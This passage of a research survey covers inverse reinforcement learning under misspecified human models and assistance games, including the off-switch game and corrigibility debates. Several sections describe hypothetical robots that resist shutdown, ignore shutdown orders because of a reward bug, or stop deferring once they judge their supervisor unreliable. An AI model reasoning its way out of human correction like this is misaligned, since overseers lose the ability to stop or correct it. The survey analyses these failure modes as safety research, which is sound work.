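The most encouraging of these results concerns people who choose how much attention to give a decision because taking in information requires effort. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that part of the person's utility can be recovered when the observer knows what they believed before they started looking. When those beliefs are completely unknown and unrestricted, the paper finds no way to identify it and describes exact identification as very unlikely. But if the beliefs depart only moderately from the true probabilities, exact identification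 is again possible in this model, even when the observer doesn't know precisely what the person believed.

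## Theorems on how much error in the behavioural model is tolerable

The No Free Lunch result concerns a learner that assumes nothing about how preferences lead to behaviour. Working systems do make an assumption, usually the Boltzmann model or a close variant, which is roughly right in some ways and wrong in others. Skalse and Abate explain that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate behavioural model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward function, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each answer, and most of the disagreement comes from how they measure error and what they allow the designer to assume.

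### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate call the learner's assumed rule f robust to misspecification with the person's actual rule g if the learned reward function, R_h, is always equivalent to the true one, R*:

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂

Two further conditions are that the model f meets the same standard when it is correct, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

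Skalse and Abate use two standards for calling R_h and R* equivalent. Under the weaker standard, the two reward functions have the same optimal policies, so a machine that perfectly maximises one also maximises the other. Under the stricter standard, they rank all policies in the same order, so R_h is still a good guide when the best policy is out of reach. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, and adding a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the situation (known as potential shaping).

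No error is tolerable in the optimality model. It fails the stricter standard even when it is correct, because people can agree on which policy is best and still rank the others differently.

The Boltzmann model does much better. It recovers the optimal policies if and only if the person's most likely action is always the truly best one,

argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q(s, a) in every situation s

and every action has some chance of being chosen (a condition that Skalse and Abate think most sensible algorithms could do without). Nothing else about the person's mistakes matters. Bob, the reluctant smoker, fails this test, because he smokes on most days.

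Recovering the full ranking is much harder. A learner using the Boltzmann model recovers it only if the person also follows that model, possibly with a different β. Suppose a customer values tea at 3, coffee at 2 and water at 1, but orders tea 50% of the time, water 30% and coffee 20%, because the water is within reach. A learner using the Boltzmann model with β = 1 correctly infers that she likes tea best. But it also infers that she values water more than coffee by ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, so if the tea runs out it will bring her water when she would prefer coffee.

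The maximum causal entropy model likewise recovers the full ranking only if the only error is in its weight α. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors under which it still recovers the optimal policies. The "most likely is best" test doesn't work here because people who follow this model may take a suboptimal action with high probability.

### A distance between reward functions

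These results are all or nothing. The 2023 paper also shows that the standard models can't tolerate a wrong discount rate or wrong assumptions about the effects of actions, although Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error of this kind would leave the learned reward's optimal policies similar to the right ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) examined such cases in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* by replacing equivalence between rewards with a distance between them.

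The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers won't do. R and 1000R are far apart, although they agree about every policy, while 0.001R and −0.001R are very close, although they disagree about every policy. The STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison") avoids this by cleaning up each reward function first. Among all the reward functions that differ from R only by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, take the one with the smallest length, c(R). Divide it by its length to get s(R). Then

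d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

A distance d of 0 between reward functions R₁ and R₂ means that they rank policies the same way, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. If a system switches to a policy that R₂ scores at least as highly as the old one, its regret is the resulting loss under R₁, as a share of the gap between R₁'s best and worst policies. This regret is at most a constant times d. A matching lower bound holds in the worst case, so worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small.

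The value 0.5, which matters below, is the distance between any reward function that ranks some policies above others and one that ranks all policies equally (whose cleaned-up version is zero). A learner could therefore guarantee a distance of at most 0.5 from the true reward function by ignoring the data and reporting that all policies are equally good. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly perpendicular reward functions, but by their definition perpendicular ones are about 0.71 apart.

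A model f is now ε-robust to g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε, with the same side conditions as before. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann or entropy model is ε-robust if and only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of their true one. This condition covers every kind of error, including a wrong list of the person's options. But it is hard to apply, as they admit, because it more or less restates the question. Their results on particular kinds of error are more informative.

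### Small changes in behaviour

A behavioural model is continuous if small changes in the reward function lead to small changes in the policy. The Boltzmann and entropy models are both continuous. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the policy. Even if a person's policy differs from the model's prediction by an arbitrarily small amount, the inferred reward function can be at the maximum distance from the true one.

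The proof needs only two opposite reward functions that lead to almost the same behaviour. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that someone who values tea over coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and that someone who values coffee over tea by 0.01 chooses tea 49.75% of the time. A bias of half a percentage point is enough to turn the first prediction into the second, although the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1. Even with no bias, it would take about 160,000 choices to tell 50.25% from an even split with reasonable confidence.

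Skalse and Abate concede that this example isn't very worrying, since the person in it hardly cares about the outcome. They then show that setting a minimum size for the reward function doesn't help, because adding the same large shaping term to both reward functions can make them as large as one likes without changing the behaviour.

This is correct, but the person in the padded example still hardly cares what happens. The theorem does not apply if the designer keeps the size of c(R), the reward that remains once shaping has been removed, between a minimum above zero and a finite maximum. The standardised reward functions within these limits form a closed and bounded set, and under the Boltzmann model no two of them produce the same policy. So distant ones can't produce policies that are arbitrarily close, and for every ε some amount of behavioural error is safe. The maximum is needed because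 people who care enormously almost always pick the best option, which hides everything else about their preferences. The argument doesn't establish how small the safe amount is. Still, the theorem seems less alarming than it sounds, because serving coffee to the person who barely prefers tea lowers their reward by only 0.01. STARC counts that as total failure because it divides by how much they care.

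### A wrong discount rate

Estimates of people's discount rates, γ, vary fairly widely, so a learner will almost certainly assume a slightly wrong value. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ, however small, breaks the guarantee for every threshold ε below 0.5. This holds for all three standard models, and for nearly any other model with exponential discounting, in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

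Suppose the person discounts at γ₁ and the learner assumes γ₂. Take any reward function R and add a shaping term built for the learner's rate:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

At the learner's rate, each step adds γ₂Φ for the situation it leads to, and the next step subtracts the same amount. The extra terms therefore cancel along every path, except for −Φ for the starting situation. No policy can change that term, so R and R′ predict the same behaviour and the learner has no grounds for choosing between them.

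At the person's own rate, they are not the same. The shaping term splits into two parts:

γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₂ − γ₁)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets cancels when rewards are discounted at γ₁, for the same reason as before. The remaining term, (γ₂ − γ₁)Φ(s′), doesn't cancel, so it acts as a real reward or penalty for reaching s′. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this term can outweigh R however close γ₂ is to γ₁.

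Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three locations. Suppose a walker can go straight home, which is worth 1 to her, or take a detour through a park, where neither leg is worth anything. Her discount factor is 0.95, but the learner assumes 0.9. A reward of −36 for the first leg of the detour and +40 for the second fits her behaviour perfectly at the learner's discount factor, because −36 + 0.9 × 40 = 0. At her own discount factor, the detour is worth −36 + 0.95 × 40 = 2, so a machine that maximised this reward function at that discount factor would send her through the park.

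That explains the failure when one judges rewards by the person's discount rate. If one judges them by the learner's rate instead, the same construction produces two people who behave identically at γ₁ although their reward functions are opposites at γ₂. The learner has to give the same answer for both. The two reward functions are a distance of 1 apart, so the answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them, which is no better than the guarantee from reporting indifference.

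Errors about the dynamics of the environment (the probabilities of what follows each action) cause the same problem. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes, and the learner has the odds slightly wrong. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for the other can leave the average reward unchanged under the assumed odds while moving it to any value under the true odds.

Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left, so they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. Without slipping, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

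Both constructions need large, finely balanced rewards when the error is small. For the walker, Φ had to exceed 20 in size before the recommendation changed, and with an assumed discount rate of 0.949 it would have to exceed 1,000. Almost no one has a reward of −900 for entering a park and 1,000 for leaving it, but something other than the behaviour has to rule such rewards out.

### A bound that grows with the model's error

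Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function with parameters θ, and the learner picks the value θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable under its assumed policy π̃. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between θ̃ and the true θ*, and the error in the behavioural model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities π* and the model's, π̃.

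Their opening theorem, however, shows that a small error in the behavioural model can cause a large error in the inferred parameters. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, a person's behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and for every reward function, and the inferred parameters could still have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

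The construction makes this person more likely to choose actions in tiny intervals around those in the dataset. In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the person overweights a tiny region around a single action by a factor of a billion, but only when θ is close to 0. The learner sees that action, which is typical of people with θ near 1, and infers that θ is about 1. Because the region is so narrow, the person's overall policy barely differs from the model.

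Hong and colleagues point out that a bias like this has to be tailored to the dataset. The dataset is likely by the theorem's definition, because the observed actions have the highest probability density. But the intervals are so narrow that the person would hardly ever choose an action inside them.

Their main theorem excludes such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that log π(a | s; θ), as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some c > 0. Then

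E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL( π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*) ) ]

The left side is an average over datasets, and the right side is an average over the situations the person actually visits. Halving the model's divergence from the person halves the bound on the squared error.

With unlimited data, the learner chooses θ̃ to minimise the average of −log π̃ over the person's actions. The randomness in the person's behaviour sets a floor on this average for any model, and at θ* the average exceeds the floor by exactly the divergence. The average at θ̃ is therefore lower than at θ* by at most the divergence. Strong log-concavity implies that it is lower by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖², and the bound follows. This version needs only the learner's model to be log-concave. The published proof, which is meant to cover finite datasets, drops a term that could have the wrong sign, so the unlimited-data version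 is safer to rely on.

The bound applies to Bob, but his craving is much too strong for it to guarantee that the learner gets the sign of his gap right. At his true gap of +1, the learner's model predicts that he abstains on 73% of days, but he abstains on 20%, a divergence of 0.61. If the learner considers gaps between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, so the bound allows an error of up to 3.4, and the actual error is 2.4. For the bound to guarantee the correct sign, Bob would have to abstain on more than about 58% of days.

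Hong and colleagues also work out what the bound implies for particular biases. If the person discounts at γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A similar formula covers people with false beliefs about what their actions lead to. Both are linear in the size of the error, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate directly. The constants are enormous, though. With five actions, a top reward of 3, an assumed rate of 0.98 and a true rate of 0.97, the formula gives 500. A model that guessed at random among the five actions would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

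Strong log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it doesn't become attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A nearly optimal policy in that grid violates the assumption.

### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

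Because the constants are so uninformative, the case for optimism depends on experiments. Hong and colleagues began with three small gridworlds in which a simulated person can head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a closer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move has a 30% chance of going astray. The learner knows everything except the value of the goal and assumes that the person is noisily optimal. In fact, the person either underestimates the chance of going astray, and so takes the dangerous route too readily, or is short-sighted and settles for the waypoint.

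As the researchers increased each bias, the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence between the person and the model, and no small divergence led to a large error. The inaccuracy of the person's beliefs predicted the error less well. In one grid, the error rose fastest as those beliefs got worse, but so did the divergence.

They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. One group of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways, and another was still learning the game. The pattern was the same for both groups.

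For the test with people, Hong and colleagues collected games from 10 players and trained a policy to imitate the pooled record, a method called behaviour cloning. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used the cloned policy in place of the true human and gave the learner a series of models that mixed it with near-optimal play. The error in the inferred position was smaller when the model contained more of the cloned policy.

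This result is encouraging, but the test is easy. Each model in the series moves straight towards the truth, and the last one is correct by construction. Somebody improving a real behavioural model might instead fix one bias and leave another that used to offset it. Pooling 10 players also hides the differences between them. The learner had to find only one number, in a game where everyone agreed on the goal.

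### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Both sets of results apply to the walker. Suppose the designer knows that going straight home is worth 1 and that the first leg of the detour is worth nothing, leaving only the value v of the second leg unknown. The walker acts on 0.95v. The learner, assuming a discount rate of 0.9, infers 0.95v/0.9, which is 5.6% too high. If it assumed 0.949 instead, the error would be about 0.1%. The error in the inferred value therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the error in the assumed discount rate, as Hong and colleagues would expect. The designer's prior knowledge rules out the solution with −36 and +40.

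Hong and colleagues rule out such solutions by assuming that a single θ* fits the data best. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, made to study misspecification separately. Skalse and Abate object that it fails in most real cases, but they agree that restricting the reward functions can make a misspecified model tolerable. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, an error in the discount rate may do no harm, because the rate no longer affects which policies are best.

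The guarantee holds only if the restricted family contains the true reward function. A designer who relies on it therefore moves some of the risk of misspecification from the behavioural model to the assumptions about what a person might want.

The definition of failure also differs between the results. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a model is not robust if there is even one bad pair of reward functions, even if the model works for nearly everyone. They suggest a weaker version. If the true reward function belongs to some "likely" set with probability 1 − δ, and the learner looks only in that set, then robustness on that set gives a guarantee with probability 1 − δ. None of these papers contains such a set for real human preferences. Hong and colleagues average over datasets and over the situations a person visits, so their bound allows large errors about behaviour in situations the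 person rarely encounters.

The two papers also measure error in the inferred preferences differently. If the customer prefers tea by 0.01 and the model infers a preference for coffee by 0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004 by Hong and colleagues' measure, but Skalse and Abate's measure counts it as a complete reversal. The better measure depends on the purpose. The squared error is closer to what the customer loses in this café. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in the parameters can cause a large loss in a new environment, and that they can't bound the loss without knowing that environment.

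The optimistic results seem the better guide when a machine has one or two unknown numbers to learn in a familiar task. They are much less useful for a machine that is meant to learn what people want in general, because no one knows how to write down a short list of candidates for what that might be.

### People who are still learning and machines with mistaken beliefs

The theorems so far assume that the person follows a fixed policy, but a newcomer to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a simple proof that watching such a person may reveal no more than their favourite action. Someone who picks the same option every time has no loss whether they love that option or like all the options equally, so watching them cannot show which is true, however long it continues.

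To find the person's favourite action, the observer gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person did last and 0 to everything else. Acting on this guess loses at most 1 more in total than the person loses while learning, or at most 1 more for each situation when there are several.

The result is better if the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule from estimates of value that gradually become correct. The observer can then treat the choices as if they came from a fixed policy and estimate the rewards from the logarithms of the choice frequencies. The fixed-policy assumption is wrong throughout, but it becomes less wrong as the person learns. If the person's total error after t choices grows like √t, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error tends to zero. The bound gets worse when some option is rarely chosen, since the observer has to estimate the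 logarithm of a very small frequency. The observer also needs to know β, although a wrong value would only rescale the estimated rewards.

Misspecification that fades with time is therefore fairly harmless, but the kind studied in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) doesn't fade by itself. The paper considers a machine that can't observe the whole situation, such as a language model that receives a user's text and clicks but has no direct access to the user's goals. The machine keeps a probability distribution over the hidden facts, updates it using an imperfect model of how those facts change, and then fits rewards to people's comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the Bradley-Terry model of those comparisons is correct and that the only error is in the distribution over the hidden facts.

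For small belief errors, their bound has roughly the form

error in the reward ≤ C₁ √(d/N) + C₂ √ε

where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of reward parameters, ε is a bound on the average error in the machine's beliefs, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem. Collecting more comparisons shrinks the first term and does nothing for the second. Once N reaches the order of 1/ε, the two terms are of similar size, and it would make more sense to improve the machine's model of the situation. As this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the leftover error always occurs.

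The bound also requires that the machine's mistakes don't build up over time, and Zolnouri and Cayci ensure this with the condition

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P measures how quickly the hidden situation becomes independent of its past, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and κ_Φ measures how similar the observations are across different hidden situations. If the observations are very revealing, κ_Φ is near 0 and κ_P has to be above 0.75. If κ_P is 0, the condition fails for any observations. This is a serious restriction when the hidden situation is a user's goal, because people often keep the same goal for a whole conversation or for years.

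### What a designer could check

Some of these conditions are easy to check. A learner that uses only one-off choices has no discount rate to get wrong, so the discount theorem doesn't apply. A designer can also test strong log-concavity for the learner's own model by calculation, without observing anyone. For one-off Boltzmann choices with rewards that are linear in θ, the condition holds as long as θ is bounded and every change in θ affects some comparison between options. But c falls quickly as the permitted range of θ grows, which weakens the guarantee.

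When choices have long-term consequences, the designer can repeat the inference with several plausible discount rates and dynamics and check whether the recommended policy changes. A change would be a clear warning, but an unchanged policy would be weaker evidence of robustness, because the learner's way of choosing between equally good fits might just happen to avoid the bad ones in these runs.

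It is harder to check whether people's most likely action is their best one, because that takes some independent knowledge of what they want. Measuring the divergence in Hong and colleagues' bound takes the same knowledge, because it compares the person's behaviour with the model's prediction under the true reward function. An ordinary test of predictive accuracy uses the inferred reward function instead, and Bob's learner would get a perfect score on it. Researchers can measure the divergence when they set the goal themselves, as in Lunar Lander, but they then have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

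## What uncertainty about preferences protects against in assistance games

Nobody can fully check a behavioural model, so it would be useful to have a machine that stays safe even when its model of people is wrong. Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell think uncertainty about people's preferences can provide this safety. A machine gains nothing from correction if it is sure of its goal. But if it is trying to do what someone wants and isn't sure what that is, it can learn from their objections, so it has a reason to ask before acting and to let people stop it.

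### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the reward given by the human's reward function, which only the human knows at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a version in which the unknown part of the reward function is a parameter θ, and both players know the prior over θ. At each step the human acts first. The robot sees the action, updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule, and then acts. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises their expected total reward.

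Ordinary IRL treats the person as acting alone. In an assistance game, the person knows that the robot is watching, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best behaviour for someone working alone is then not always best. The human often does better by choosing actions that teach the robot, and the robot does better by looking for information. Nobody has to program in either behaviour, because both follow from the shared reward.

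To update its probabilities, the robot needs a behavioural model, just as an IRL learner does.

### A machine that gains from an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known argument for the approach, using a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

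A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for this person therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, so the robot compares

acting: E[U]  switching off: 0  waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

For every possible value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

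Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, and it gains something even when it is nearly certain. If the action had a 99% chance of being good, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. (Waiting is free in this game. With a real person, whose time is worth something, the robot wouldn't interrupt them for a gain of 0.2.)

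The argument depends on a link between the human's decision and U. If lightning hit the off switch at random, waiting would be a gamble between U and 0, and the robot could always do at least as well by picking whichever looked better. So the robot has a reason to protect the switch only if it believes the person pressing it knows something about U.

This is an advance on a machine with a fixed objective. Designers had worried that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Earlier fixes had at best made the machine indifferent to the switch, whereas in the off-switch game it has a positive reason to keep it.

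### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that the robot believes the human makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.2

This is less than 4, so the robot acts without waiting. With an error rate of e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so waiting and acting are equally good when e is one third. The robot is as uncertain about U as before. Only its model of the human has changed, and this has removed its reason to defer.

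The model can be wrong in either direction, and the costs differ:

| Robot's belief about the human | True error rate | What the robot does | Expected value | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | Waits | 8 | 8 |
| Never errs | 40% | Waits | 3.2 | 4 |
| Errs 40% of the time | 0% | Acts | 4 | 8 |
| Errs 40% of the time | 40% | Acts | 4 | 4 |

The loss here is 0.8 when the robot trusts a fallible person too much and 4 when it trusts a perfect one too little, because in the second case it takes the harmful action every time the person would have stopped it. With other numbers, trusting too much could cause the larger loss.

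Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong. They also prove that a robot that is certain of U will wait only for a perfectly rational human.

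For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they work out how much better waiting is than the best alternative:

σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and a correction means that the human overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply the human's decision responds to U. If the decision doesn't respond to U at all, the first term is zero, and extra uncertainty gives the robot no reason to wait.

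The robot can trust a Boltzmann human a little more than one who errs at a fixed rate, because the Boltzmann human errs less often when more is at stake. In the numerical example, the robot would break even with a Boltzmann human who blocked the good action 37% of the time but allowed the bad one only 26% of the time.

Real people needn't follow either pattern. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and of the human's mistakes, and show that the choice depends on just five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those cases. Waiting beats acting if

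P(bad) × P(human stops it, if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(human stops it, if good) × average gain

With an error rate of 40%, the left side is 0.2 × 0.6 × 20 = 2.4 and the right side is 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2. By the same inequality, a supervisor who never blocks a good action is worth waiting for even if they catch only one harmful action in a hundred, but one who catches every harmful action is not worth waiting for if they also block more than half of the good ones. A robot could therefore stop deferring to a nervous supervisor even though their nervousness is what leads them to catch harmful actions.

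All five numbers are the robot's own beliefs. Wängberg and colleagues also model a human who errs as a rational human who has the opposite utility function with some probability. This is mathematically convenient and reintroduces Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it defer more readily, but it also gets less done for the human. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian calculation. This is a sensible goal, but a robot can achieve it only if its model of the human is right.

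### Orders that the robot can't explain

In the off-switch game, the robot simply has beliefs about U. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that has to get its beliefs from the human's orders. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something it considers better. The human's reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and the robot has to estimate the weights.

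If its model is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns the weights, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the human. This is desirable when the model is correct, but Milli and colleagues then gave the robot incorrect models.

A wrong rationality parameter β is harmless for a robot that uses the weights that make past orders most probable, because it rescales all the weights equally and so doesn't change which action the robot chooses. The fully Bayesian robot, which is optimal when the model is right, doesn't have this protection, because β determines how strongly the orders count relative to its prior.

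Wrong features are more serious. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot whose model left out some features obeyed less often than it should have and could end up doing worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included superfluous features obeyed more often than necessary, but still did better than blindly obedient robots and eventually did as well as possible.

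A missing feature can cause a robot to disobey. Suppose a robot waiter assumes that a customer's enjoyment of coffee rises or falls linearly with cup size. Under this assumption, any customer who isn't indifferent to size should want either a small or a large. So when someone orders a medium, the robot concludes that the customer has made a mistake and brings a large. An extra feature, such as whether the cup is medium, would let the robot make sense of the order. The robot would learn to give this feature a weight near zero if it turned out not to matter, but it can't learn a weight for a feature it doesn't have.

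Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether it can find feature weights that explain each order on its own. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

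The test detects only errors that make the human's orders look strange. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts perfectly that the human will order "the action", passes the test, and then performs the bad version forever. If the good version was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down. Bob's learner would also pass this kind of test.

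### A sign error

Carey's main example is a programming mistake. A robot can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot's reward function is 2 + 52θ.

The faulty robot is properly uncertain about θ. But it calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no order from the human can change its choice. It takes the risky plan and carries on even when the human tells it halfway through to shut down. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each, so the expected value is negative whatever strategy the human follows, and the human would do better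 not to play.

Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper doesn't cover this robot, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. For the theorem to protect people, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and its designers would have to implement that uncertainty without a bug. But an off switch is supposed to protect people when designers have made mistakes like these.

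Wiring the robot to obey every shutdown command raises the human's expected value to 0.9 in Carey's game, but the faulty robot still has a reason to avoid situations in which anyone can give the command. Rewarding it for shutting down makes even a robot without the fault shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing fails as soon as the robot can gain anything by avoiding the switch.

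Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system should have a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't construct an example. If this works, the safety comes mainly from the module and less from uncertainty about preferences.

### The same uncertainty with another model of the human

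Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example subtler than a sign error, in which the robot's reward function and prior contain no error but the human still can't correct the robot.

A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and each has one block left. Shape A requires the human's block to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the human works as if alone and picks at random among equally good moves. Under this assumption, someone building A would always choose the side, and someone building B would choose it half the time.

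Suppose the human wants shape A, but the robot starts with only a 30% probability on A. If the human plays at the side, the robot's probability for A rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, which is still less than half, so the robot completes shape B. If the human plays on top, the robot becomes certain of B. The human gets the wrong shape either way. This happens whenever the robot starts with a probability of more than two thirds on B, and assuming a more rational human doesn't prevent it.

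The robot can avoid this by assuming that the human anticipates how it will interpret each move. Someone who wanted B would then place a block on top, which is unambiguous, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the human wants A. With this behavioural model, the human can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start.

Other researchers have worried that this kind of interpretation goes wrong if people aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it makes the robot more responsive to the human whether or not the model is accurate. That seems right, but a more responsive robot can still infer the wrong preference. A person who wants B and starts at the side without meaning to signal anything will now get A.

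### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers now might later have a reason to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a limitation that the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had other sources, they write, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this means the proposal fails as a way to keep machines correctable. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument with an AI that has three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and gives each a probability of one third. The AI starts to pursue U₁, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that U₁ was wrong. It now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

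Suppose the best compromise the AI can find scores 50 under either function. If it shuts down, the humans will pursue what they really want and score 60 under whichever function is correct, because they know what they are aiming at, even though they are less capable than the AI. The AI therefore shuts down, as Russell would hope.

But the AI can also avoid the switch, study the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that function with all its ability. If this scores 95, it beats shutting down. An AI that foresees this will resist the switch while it is still uncertain.

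Arbital argues that trying to prevent this by making the correct function impossible to learn defeats the purpose. The AI defers only because it believes that human behaviour tracks the correct function, and if the behaviour does track it, the AI can learn the function from that behaviour. An AI that can't resolve its uncertainty will just maximise the average of the remaining candidates.

Let T be the utility function that the AI would have after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably collect. Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI would be about as correctable as one that had started with T as a fixed goal. If T is what people want, nobody needs the off switch, but if it isn't, the earlier uncertainty hasn't helped. The AI will also resist attempts to edit its learning rule, since a different rule would lead it to something other than T.

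Scott Alexander published a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Alexander imagines an AI that cares about people's favourite colour but has misunderstood everything else about them. When they try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, is told red, and then kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

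Russell objected that an AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. With a weak prior, it would keep asking permission and acting cautiously. He also argued that the off-switch result applies to "keep observing" as much as to any other action, so unless the AI is already certain how the human will decide, it should announce that it intends to keep observing and let the human veto this.

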